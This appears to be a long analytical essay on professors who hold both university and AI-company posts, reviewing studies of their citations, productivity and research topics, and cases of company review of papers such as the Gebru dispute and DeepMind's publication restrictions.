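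Counting start-ups is also an odd way to measure how well a university does its job. Gofman and Jin did not directly examine the quality of students' training, as Metz (2019) pointed out when reporting on an earlier version of the study. Their count of founders leaves out a graduate who joins a laboratory and makes an important discovery there.

If their explanation is right, and students do worse because a professor is no longer there to teach them, then a professor who is there half the week should do less harm than one who has resigned. This gives some support to defenders of dual appointments. But Gofman and Jin remark that founding a start-up is especially attractive to professors who can keep a tenured post while doing it. The same is presumably true of a job at Google, so letting professors keep their posts may itself add to the departures.

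Departments can hire replacements, but numbers are only part of the problem. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that he lost 10 to 15 of about 200 academics to industry each year and gained about five in return. He had hired about 50 in three years, and encouraged recruits to think of a career as a series of round trips between university and industry. Moore himself had spent eight years at Google, and soon announced that he was leaving the university again. In the version of the study that Metz described, students were even less likely to found a start-up when the replacement came from a lower-ranked university.

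### Fewer critics

A department could teach its students well and still be unwilling to criticise the companies that supply its computers. Meredith Whittaker, of the foundation behind the Signal messaging service, made this argument about the whole field in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argues that the progress of the previous decade owed less to new scientific ideas than to huge amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies control. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore depend on those companies, which gain influence over what the public learns about AI and the business behind it. She calls this capture and compares it to the Cold War, when the American military paid for much of the country's science, shaped what scholars studied and punished some who dissented.

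In a later post, Whittaker described dual appointments as a kind of discount on computing power. An academic can pay full price, which nobody in a university can afford at the largest scale, or get the computing power cheaply by "yoking yourself to Big Tech". Defenders of dual appointments also argue that professors need the companies' machines. They regard access to the machines as a benefit to research, while Whittaker sees that need as the source of the companies' power.

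Something like this happened with social media data. Facebook restricted what outside researchers could collect after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which an academic had passed data on tens of millions of users to a political consultancy. Anja Bechmann, who studies social media at Aarhus University, told Matthews that academics would now have to work with the company directly. Facebook could then choose both the researchers and the questions.

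Facebook also kept the right to veto or edit papers that used data it had supplied, according to Bloomberg's *If You're a Facebook User, You're a Research Subject*. None of the professors interviewed knew of a paper it had blocked, but many said the arrangement led academics to propose studies the company was unlikely to object to. Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist who had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought researchers would inevitably avoid potentially critical work unless they had a guaranteed right to publish. A veto can discourage such work even if the company never uses it, in which case a search for suppressed papers would find nothing.

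Moore was frank about the pressure on a dean, telling Matthews that he would not speak out against a specific company unless he knew it was doing something really bad. If a company had merely frustrated him, he said, "it does not make good business sense to moan about it publicly". Some people at Princeton University worried that a nearby Google laboratory would make professors, even those with no connection to it, seem less independent when they criticised Google's competitors. Those who studied politically sensitive questions were the most concerned, and often turned down company money.

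Whittaker's argument has weak points. Companies compete, so a professor who offends Google can in principle go to Meta, which was hardly an option for a physicist who had offended the Pentagon. This competition helps a researcher with a complaint about one company more than one who wants strict regulation of them all. Her argument also applies mainly to work that needs the largest models. A professor who studies small models, or the effects of AI on workers, can manage without a company's computers.

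### The comparison with tobacco

The best-known attempt to count company ties, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), draws a comparison with the tobacco industry, which deliberately misled the public. It begins in the 1950s, when tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking caused lung cancer by setting up a research council. By 1986 the council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of the money went to topics other than the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The companies could mislead the public by choosing which topics to fund, without anyone falsifying a result.

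Abdalla and Abdalla then looked for company money in AI research. They checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 technology companies. The percentages in the table leave out professors who had not published enough information to classify.

| Professors at the four universities | Had received research money or awards from a company | Had any financial tie, past or present |
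|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The last column counts current jobs, but also fellowships during a professor's PhD and summer internships, perhaps 20 years earlier, so it doesn't show how many professors held a dual appointment. The paper discloses that Mohamed Abdalla was once an intern at Google, which also counts as a tie by this measure.

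Abdalla and Abdalla also could not classify the research funding of 118 of the 267 computer science professors. The share who had received company money would be 29% if none of those 118 had received any, and 73% if all of them had. The paper's figures also give little reason to think that companies had singled out ethics researchers for grants, since 58% of ethics researchers had received company money, the same share as for AI professors in general.

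Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot show that technology companies intend to influence academics, because the proof against tobacco companies came from internal documents released in litigation. They accept that four elite universities do not represent all of academia and that most people consider technology a net benefit to society. They also accept that the comparison with tobacco companies is polarising, which is partly why they chose it. Colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research, and took the question more seriously after tobacco was mentioned. Choosing the comparison for this effect may be good teaching, but it is a reason to judge the paper's numbers separately from the comparison.

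Abdalla and Abdalla's figures count the professors who had been exposed to a company's influence but do not measure the effect of that influence. Companies may prefer to fund people who already agree with them, in which case the money would not change anyone's mind. Detecting an effect would require comparing what researchers with and without ties concluded about the same question, or following the same researchers before and after they took the money. Abdalla and Abdalla did neither, and their sample would not have allowed the first comparison for ethics researchers, because only one of the 33 had no known tie. If exposure is nearly universal, its effects are very hard to measure, which should make both sides less confident.

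Abdalla and Abdalla reply that industry money has biased research in other fields, and that computer scientists who think they are immune have offered no evidence. They also point out that Google once questioned a critical report on its academic funding because a rival, Oracle, had paid the organisation that wrote it. By the same reasoning, research funded by Google is open to question too. These arguments give a general reason for suspicion, but they do not show that industry money has biased AI professors.

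Technology companies still have academic critics. In 2017 the data scientist Cathy O'Neil wrote that academics were "asleep at the wheel" on the harms of technology. According to Matthews, this drew strong rebuttals, particularly from scholars in the humanities and social sciences, who pointed to their own criticism of technology companies. Many of these scholars could presumably work without the companies' data and machines, so their example does not show whether computer scientists feel equally free to criticize. Some company employees have also been critics, including Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote a critical paper on large language models while at Google and left in the dispute over it.

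Critics of dual appointments also disagree about company funding of academic research. Every critic who spoke to Axios in 2018 wanted companies to support more of it through endowed chairs, fellowships and grants. Abdalla and Abdalla see such grants as a way of gaining influence. A professor who gave up a post at Facebook and took a Facebook grant instead would satisfy Recht's objection but would still have a tie to the company in Abdalla and Abdalla's table. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests that researchers consider refusing both collaborations and funding.

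Abdalla and Abdalla themselves would still let companies fund technical work, and ask for financial independence only from people who study technology's effects on society. Interpretability and evaluation are hard to place under that rule. Their methods are technical, but a researcher who finds that a model misleads its users has also learned something about its effect on society.

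## Whether a company post changes the research

Abdalla and Abdalla could not tell whether company ties had changed what professors wrote, partly because almost everyone in their sample had such ties. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) avoided this problem by comparing researchers with themselves. Many academics with a company affiliation write some papers with company colleagues and others, in the same year, with a university team. If the two sets of papers differ, the reason can't be that companies hire better researchers, because the same person worked on both.

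### The same researcher in two jobs

Yue, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, searched a publications database and found 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company on a single paper. The main sample is the papers they published in the years when they did so. It contains 77,847 paper-researcher pairs, or about 62,000 separate papers. Joelle Pineau, for example, was a professor at McGill University and a vice-president of research at Facebook. She wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" in 2018 with colleagues from industry. Her papers on cancer treatment in mice, ethical problems in dialogue systems and the control of a smart wheelchair had only university co-authors.

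The raw difference between company and university papers is enormous. At the leading AI conferences, papers with no company involvement received an average of 38 citations in five years, and papers with some received 115. Most of this gap comes from who works for companies. Among the papers in Yue's own sample, all by people with both affiliations, the averages were about 24 and 41. Yue then compared papers by the same person in the same year, using an equation of this form:

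*Y* = β*C* + researcher-year effect + university effect + δ*X* + error

*Y* is the number of citations a paper received in five years, relative to the average for its field. *C* is the share of the authors' affiliations that are companies, and *X* covers the size and experience of the team. The researcher-year effect removes anything that was true of that person in that year, such as being unusually productive or fashionable. β is the remaining difference between a paper with only company affiliations and one with none. Yue estimated that the paper with only company affiliations receives between 12% and 44% more citations. The range is wide because a few papers attract thousands of citations, and the statistical methods give those papers different weights.

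Only 5% of the papers had nothing but company affiliations, so the headline figures apply to an unusual case. If a paper has one author who works for Google, one who lists both Google and Berkeley, and two who are Berkeley students, its *C* is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.375. Yue's estimates imply that it would get about 5% to 15% more citations than a purely academic paper.

Full company involvement made the most difference among highly cited papers and much less among those near the bottom. It raised the chance that a paper would be among the most cited 5% from roughly six in 100 to nine in 100. The effect was also greater at companies that published a lot of research, which Yue used as a rough measure of their resources. More than 20 companies contributed to the effect, including Google, Tencent and Baidu, but it was found mostly at large technology companies.

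Most of the researchers Yue studied listed both affiliations in only one year, so the sample probably includes visitors, consultants and people changing jobs, not only people who formally divided their week between the two.

### Better resources, narrower choice

Yue explains the results with a simple model. A researcher has several ideas, each with a scientific value *S* and a value to the company *F*. She picks the idea with the highest *S* at a university and the one with the highest *F* at a company, but the company's machines, data and engineers multiply the scientific value of her work by *R*.

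Suppose, to invent an example, that she has two ideas.

| | Scientific value | Value to the company | Result at the university | Result at the company, *R* = 1.1 | Result at the company, *R* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 1 | 10 | Not chosen | Not chosen |
| Project B | 8 | 6 | Not chosen | 8.8 | 12 |

At the university, the researcher chooses project A and produces a paper worth 10. At the company she chooses project B, which would be worth 8 without the company's resources. Science gains from the company job if those resources multiply the paper's value by 1.5, to 12, but loses if they multiply it by only 1.1, to 8.8. The break-even multiplier is 10/8, or 1.25.

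The company's choice of project sacrifices some value even when the company paper is the better one. If the researcher could use the company's machines on project A, the result would be worth 15. Defenders of dual appointments usually compare the company post with an academic post that has few resources, and the company post may well win that comparison by 12 to 10. A government considering buying computers for universities should look at the value of 15. Yue is wary of giving such resources to AI researchers in general, because public money might displace what companies already spend. Yue thinks they would be better used for AI research in fields that companies neglect, such as medicine and the earth sciences.

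The model also predicts the pattern at the top. Suppose the researcher has a third idea, worth 20 to science and 9 to the company. She would pick it in either job, so the company doesn't restrict her, and with *R* at 1.5 the paper is worth 30 instead of 20. Yue's real example is a 2015 paper that Geoffrey Hinton wrote with colleagues at Google on distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a large one. Google had an obvious use for models small enough to run on a phone. The work also continued Hinton's academic research on neural networks, and Google's speech and image data let the team show that the method worked at scale. A conference rejected the paper, but it had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023.

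The model is much less reassuring about research that could hurt the company. Suppose the researcher's best idea is instead a test that would show the company's chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. The test has a scientific value of 12 and a negative value to the company. (Yue assumes that every project has a positive value to the company, but the rule for choosing is the same.) At the university she runs the test and produces a paper worth 12, while at the company she does project B, which is also worth 12 when *R* is 1.5. The two papers might get the same number of citations, but if she worked at the company, nobody outside it would learn about the chatbot's dangerous advice.

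The model also assumes that *R* is the same for every project. In practice, it is close to 1 for the proof of a theorem and enormous for interpretability research on secret weights. A company post could therefore have a modest effect on research on average but a very large effect on some kinds of safety research.

### The shift in topics

Yue found the shift in topics that the model predicts. Papers with full company involvement were about 7 percentage points more likely to be in computer science, 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine and 2.3 points less likely to be in biochemistry. Few of these researchers' papers were in medicine or biochemistry to begin with, so the drops are large in relative terms, at about half for medicine and about three-quarters for biochemistry.

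This is good evidence that people do different work in their two jobs, but weaker evidence that the company job changed what they worked on overall. According to a profile that Yue quotes, Pineau tended to work on healthcare at McGill. If a professor keeps her medical projects at the university, her company papers will contain less medicine than her university papers, even if she does as much medicine as before. The company job may also have kept her from starting medical projects she would otherwise have taken on. Yue's comparison would miss this because it covers only the years in which she had both affiliations.

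The subject labels are also very broad. Papers on Simon DeDeo's two questions about social media, one about how people think and the other about how long they stay, could easily get the same label.

### Citations and prestige

Yue uses citations to measure scientific quality, as most research of this kind does. But people also cite papers because they have heard of them or use the software described in them. To show that the effect is large, Yue compares it with an estimate that the status of winning a Howard Hughes medical award raises a scientist's citations by about 30%. If status alone can do that much, Google's name on a paper might account for a good part of the 12% to 44%, which would weaken Yue's explanation. Yue notes elsewhere that AI researchers tend to see company involvement as a mark of prestige. Well-resourced companies have a larger effect, but this doesn't rule out status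 as the cause, since the companies with the most machines are also the most famous.

Researchers may also take their most promising ideas to the company, so Yue accepts that the main estimate is a correlation, not a measure of what would happen if researchers were assigned to jobs at random. One check was limited to papers by people who had worked together before, on the theory that these teams are less likely to have formed around one exciting idea. The lowest estimate fell only slightly, from 12.5% to 10.8%. The main estimate could also be too low, because professors may use ideas from the company in their university papers, which would make the two sets of papers look more alike.

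The data don't include papers that a company stopped. Yue doubts that this explains the result, because a company is more likely to stop a paper that threatens its business than one that is scientifically weak. That seems right as a defence of the average, but readers still can't learn from the data what was in the missing papers.

The age of the data is a more serious problem for applying the study now. Yue counted citations over five years, so the citation results cover only papers from before 2018. At that time, Google and Facebook were publishing a great deal, and a university group could still train a respectable model. The estimated effect was larger for papers after 2010 (19% instead of 12.5% by the same method), which is consistent with company resources becoming more important. Whether it kept growing is unknown. In a CV, Yue (2024) still listed the paper as in preparation for submission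 to a journal.

### What happens after a full move

Studies of people who leave universities for companies have much more negative findings. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, by the Chicago economist Ufuk Akcigit and three co-authors, links publication records to United States payroll data. It compares academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved to another academic employer, since both groups were willing to change jobs. The 65% fall in yearly papers is the gap between the two groups three years after the move. By then the people in industry were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year.

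Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar result with different data. They matched people who had written conference papers to online career profiles, and compared those who moved to one of six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track posts. After five years, those at the companies were publishing 57% fewer papers. Their AI papers had fallen by 46% and their papers in the rest of computer science by 65%. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result, along with nearly 2,000 in other areas. They treat these totals with caution because the people who went to companies had been publishing at a rapidly rising rate before they moved, perhaps in the hope of a job offer, and might have slowed down anyway.

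Both comparisons probably exaggerate how much less research people do at companies. A new professor takes on doctoral students, whose papers carry her name, and she needs publications to win tenure. A researcher at a company may have neither students nor a reason to write everything up, so she can do just as much research but publish much less. The unpublished research is still of no use to readers outside the company.

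The AI papers that did appear were more often influential. Among researchers whose work received any citations, those who moved to the six companies became more likely than the professors to produce AI papers in the most cited tenth, but less likely to produce such papers in other areas of computer science. Yue found something similar, and both results are ambiguous. Company resources may have made the AI papers better, or the companies may have released only the better ones.

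Industry research seems to be less novel, however. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* cites a 2025 article by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues showing that scholars who move to industry produce less novel work. An earlier paper by the same group, as Miserocchi and colleagues summarise it, found that citations increased only temporarily after a move. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) examined 25 years of papers and found that those by company-only teams were more likely to be highly cited, while those by academic teams were more likely to be novel. These findings don't contradict Yue's, because a paper that makes a popular method run twice as fast may be useful to thousands of people without being very original.

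### Company money without a company job

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), by Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues at the University of Göttingen, examines funding instead of employment. It sorts 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders they acknowledge. The median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding.

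These figures resemble Yue's raw gap more than the within-person one, because companies presumably fund researchers who are already doing well, and the study doesn't adjust for that. The funding categories are also imprecise. A paper by Google employees working on their ordinary salaries may name no funder and so count as unfunded. The correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133. Squaring it, the usual calculation, shows that funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% the paper reports.

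The title also says that company-funded papers show "greater insularity", meaning that they tend to cite each other. They cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average across all types of funding, but the margin was even larger for publicly funded papers citing each other and for unfunded papers citing each other. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years, compared with 5.0 for work cited by unfunded papers. Neither result suggests that company money has cut these researchers off from the rest of the field.

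### How the studies fit together

| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Yue | Papers by the same person in the same year, with more or less company involvement | 12% to 44% more citations for a paper with full company involvement |
| *Attention and Money Is All You Need* | Academics who moved to industry and academics who moved within academia | About 65% fewer papers a year after three years |
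| Miserocchi and colleagues | People who joined six large companies and people who took tenure-track posts | 57% fewer papers after five years, but more highly cited AI papers |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers with company funding and other papers | Median of 86 citations, against 44 with other funding and 10 with none |

Yue measured citations per paper, while the studies of moves mostly counted papers, so both sets of results can be true. For example, a professor who publishes ten papers a year with 20 citations each gets 200 citations in all. If she moves to a company and publishes 3.5 papers a year, each with 44% more citations than before, her yearly total falls to about 100. These figures combine estimates for different people and periods, so the total is only an illustration. But because total citations can fall while citations per paper rise, the average per paper is a poor way to judge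 whether a move was good for science.

The studies may disagree about citations because they cover different stages of researchers' careers. If the gain from company work fades after a few years, as Jurowetzki's group found, a study covering only the years when people hold both affiliations would show the gain but not the later decline.

The important comparison for dual appointments is between what a professor publishes from both jobs and what she would have published from one, but none of these studies makes it. Yue left out productivity on purpose, because researchers choose how to divide their time. The studies of moves cover people who changed employers, whereas a professor who keeps a laboratory on campus has students who go on publishing whatever the company does. Her output should therefore fall by less than 65%, though how much less is unclear.

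Akcigit and his co-authors also found that, among AI researchers whose main job was in academia, the share with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Earnings from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6% of their income. The job figures include second jobs of every kind, and both sets of figures leave out most consulting, which doesn't go through the payroll. Akcigit's team defined the main job as the one that paid more, so a professor who split her week equally between Berkeley and Google would probably have counted as working in industry. Some of the people counted as leaving academia may still have worked there part-time.

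### The choice of topics in safety research

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether companies avoid uncomfortable subjects, which citations can't show. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they sorted papers by subject. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and put them into categories. They published a journal version in IEEE Access in 2026.

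The companies' safety research concentrated on the period before a product's release. Much of it covered testing models and alignment, which here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Academics did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and his co-authors also searched all 9,439 papers for words related to risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical advice. These words appeared in about 4% of the company papers and 6% of the academic ones.

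Yue's model would predict much of this. Training an AI system to follow instructions is valuable to science and improves the product, so a researcher might choose it at a university or a company. A study of whether people become addicted to a chatbot is much less useful to the company that sells it. Strauss and his co-authors found no papers on addiction from the companies, but they found none from the universities either.

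The small gap between 4% and 6% is, if anything, the more surprising result. It suggests that working for a company is not the main reason for the shortage of research on everyday use. A likelier reason is that outsiders rarely see companies' records of what users do with their products. Academics are free to ask how a chatbot affects its users but have little data to study, and people at the company have less reason to publish what they find. A dual appointment could in theory solve both problems, but only if the professor could use the company's data and publish under the university's rules, and the usual contract does not allow both.

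Academic and company papers differ more on individual subjects than in the total. Misinformation came up in academic papers almost three times as often as in company papers, and medical settings about two and a half times as often. Company papers covered factual errors and faulty code about twice as often as academic papers did. Customers complain about a chatbot that makes things up, so a company has a commercial reason to work on the problem. On these figures, companies do study some of their products' faults, and they seem readiest to study the ones that cost them sales.

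The counts are small, though. The misinformation figures are 53 academic papers and eight company papers, after crediting each institution only for its share of the authors. A keyword search of titles and abstracts will also miss papers that use different words. In the same study, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company post draws people away from safety altogether.

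Strauss and his co-authors blame both commercial incentives and a school of thought whose main concern is AI causing a catastrophe. These causes have different implications for dual appointments, because a researcher who joins Anthropic already fearing a catastrophe will work on alignment there, and might have done the same at Stanford. The company has selected someone with certain views without changing them. The study can't distinguish her from a colleague who changed subjects after being hired. It also assigns each author to a single institution, so it has no data on what people with two employers choose to study.

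### Whether results favour the employer

A company post could also affect a paper's conclusions, which is what most people fear about conflicts of interest. There is very little direct evidence on this in AI. The studies above count papers and citations or sort papers by subject, and none tests whether researchers with ties to a company reach more favorable conclusions about its products than researchers without such ties.

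Medical researchers have often compared company-funded studies with other studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that did this for drugs and medical devices. Studies with company sponsors were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions, yet by the usual checks on method they were no worse than the others. This suggests that the bias enters through choices such as what to compare the drug with and which results to report, and that careful reading may not be enough to detect it.

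A dual appointment is a personal tie to a company, which is different from company sponsorship of a study. Rosa Ahn and colleagues, in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (2017), looked at 195 drug trials published in 2013. Results were positive in 103 of the 132 trials (78%) where a lead researcher had a financial tie to the drug's maker, compared with 33 of the 63 (52%) where none did. The association remained after they allowed for who had funded the trial. It does not prove that the ties caused the results, since a company may prefer to hire researchers already studying its most promising drugs.

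The pattern also appears outside drug research. Lenard Lesser and colleagues (2007) examined articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. None of the experimental studies funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. The number of studies was small, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of paper. A drug trial tests whether a particular product works, and its sponsor badly wants it to. Most papers by professors at Google or Meta are very different. If a paper describes a new way of training neural networks, other people will try the method and drop it if it fails. An evaluation of the employer's own model is much more like a drug trial. The researcher has to choose the questions, the rival models and what counts as a pass, and similar choices seem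 to cause the problems in drug trials.

Outsiders can repeat an AI test far more cheaply than a clinical trial, provided that the model is public and the company hasn't changed it since. But researchers generally have to register a drug trial before it starts, so others can notice if the results never appear. AI researchers have no such general duty, so an evaluation that turns out badly can go unpublished without anyone outside the company knowing it took place.

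## Who decides which company research is published

A researcher at an AI company needs the company's permission to publish, so an unflattering evaluation must first pass the company's review. Suppose a professor who works half time at Google is writing a paper with one of her doctoral students on why chatbots invent medical references. A month before the conference deadline, they find that Google's Gemini does worse than two open models, whose weights anyone can download.

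The professor first submits the draft inside Google. In 2020 the company expected papers two weeks before a deadline, according to a staff email from Jeff Dean, who then led its AI research. Colleagues read the draft for errors and missing references. Google also checks for trade secrets in its standard review, eight current and former employees told Reuters in a story summarised by Techzine. If the professor has mentioned how many chips Google used to train Gemini, for example, she can usually solve the problem by cutting the number.

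Lawyers may also want to consider patents. In many countries an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent loses the right to one, so a company may hold a paper until it has filed. A company may also delay a paper for security reasons. If a paper explained how to make Gemini reveal users' private data, Google would want to fix the flaw before publication. Independent security researchers often wait too, commonly for 90 days.

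None of this gives Google a reason to object to the finding that Gemini did worst, so if it objects, it is protecting its reputation. It can ask the authors to soften a sentence, delay publication, remove the Gemini results or the professor's name, or withdraw the paper. Without the Gemini results, the paper would still be accurate and might still be useful to other researchers, but readers would not learn that Gemini was the most likely of the three models to invent a medical reference.

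The student gives the authors some leverage because, unless she has been an intern at Google or signed some other agreement with it, she can publish her tests of the two open models under the university's name. But she also needs her professor's advice and references, and the professor wants to stay on good terms with Google. Using only open models also helps, because it leaves the company with few trade secrets to protect. The company can still worry about its reputation, as two disputes at Google in 2020 showed.

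### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. The paper surveyed existing research on large language models and included no experiments on Google's own. It warned about the energy needed to train these models, the prejudices they pick up from text on the web, and how easily readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

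Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Dean wrote in his email that the authors had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that without answers she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. In a post reproduced by the news site Thred, she wrote that she had found out from a member of her team.

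People who cite the case often simplify it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) states that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work. The paper had not yet been published, and Google has disputed that it fired her. Nobody disputes that Google asked its employees to take their names off the paper, which criticised a technology the company was selling.

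"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 under four names: Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington; her doctoral student Angelina McMillan-Major; Timnit Gebru; and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin disguise for Margaret Mitchell, who led a Google team with Gebru. According to a note in the paper, it had seven authors, and an employer had required some of them to remove their names. Google could not stop the paper because it had no power over a professor and a student in Seattle. University co-authors can therefore keep a company from blocking a paper, though they can't protect the company employees who worked on it.

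### The "sensitive topics" review

A few weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed that Google had added another round of review for papers on what it called sensitive topics. Employees told them the review had begun in June 2020, before the Gebru dispute. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. HR Career's *Google baulks at research terms* gives a longer list that includes the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, insurance, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

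Google said internally that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The concern is reasonable for some of the topics. Software that guesses a person's politics from a photograph could do harm, and a lawyer or policy specialist might notice a danger that an engineer had missed. But spotting such dangers is not a public relations team's job, and the public would especially want independent research on bias in Google's services.

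The timing of the consultation also matters, because research stopped early leaves less evidence. When a researcher drops an idea after a discouraging meeting with the lawyers, there is no draft and there are no annoyed authors who may talk to a reporter, as there are when reviewers block a finished paper.

In at least three cases, reviewers asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see next on services such as YouTube. The draft raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation, according to a passage quoted in Hasnain's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. A manager told the authors to strike a positive tone but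 not to hide from the real challenges. Reuters found that the published version instead described how such systems could promote accurate information and fairness. It did not credit the Google researchers.

In another case, Google reviewed a study of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released to the public. Nicholas Carlini of Google led the study with co-authors from several universities and companies, some of whom were doctoral students. They showed that GPT-2 could repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. According to Reuters, Google's review took more than 100 emails, and the authors removed a discussion of how such leaks might break copyright or privacy law. The paper kept its main finding. Google presumably did not want its own employees to write a legal argument that could be used against it in court.

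### Tighter rules since 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive.

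Companies withhold research largely because of competition. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind almost every current chatbot, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times they could not imagine the company releasing that paper now. A company that spends billions of dollars on research has an obvious reason to keep the results from its rivals, and companies in other industries are not expected to give theirs away.

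DeepMind reportedly held back other papers for reasons besides competition in this sense. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays reports that it blocked some papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with rival models and some that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, the latter because it did not want to seem hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies. If every company followed both rules, only outsiders could tell the public about a serious fault in a leading model.

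DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. All these accounts come from the same newspaper story and anonymous scientists. They are good evidence that the rules changed, but they don't show how many papers DeepMind blocked or delayed.

Even a delay can harm a professor with a dual appointment. AI companies replace their best models so often that a paper about one may be out of date after six months. A doctoral student on the paper could miss a season of job applications. The professor can warn her students only if she knows before the project begins that the company will consider it strategic.

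Yann LeCun argued that companies would have to stay open about their research because the best scientists would refuse to work for those that weren't. DeepMind's recent loss of staff is a partial test of this claim. According to figures from the British company Zeki Data, described by Nolan, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for every one in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it less attractive to people who care about research. But current and former staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. About 60% of the people who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which all control what their researchers publish too, so openness was probably not their main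 concern.

In the autumn of 2025 Meta added a further review for papers from FAIR, LeCun's own laboratory. It wanted FAIR to do more for its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. The Information reported that the changes bothered LeCun so much that he talked to colleagues about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist. He was also aggrieved that Meta had just named somebody else chief scientist of its new superintelligence group, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Meta's spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", in a statement quoted in heise online's *FAIR*. Both accounts may be accurate, because a review can slow researchers down or make them more cautious without rejecting a paper.

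WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI might harm the economy, such as through job losses. Landymore writes in Futurism that four people told WIRED about the change and that at least two economic researchers had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that a company in OpenAI's position should build solutions as well as describe problems.

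Ronnie Chatterji, the Duke professor on leave, ran this research at the time and reported to OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is responsible for its dealings with governments. This arrangement created a conflict of interest because the global affairs department had authority over the economists, and a study forecasting heavy job losses would make the department's work harder. Nothing in the reports shows that Chatterji changed or suppressed a result. Google adopted a similar structure in August 2026, when it decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access and independence.

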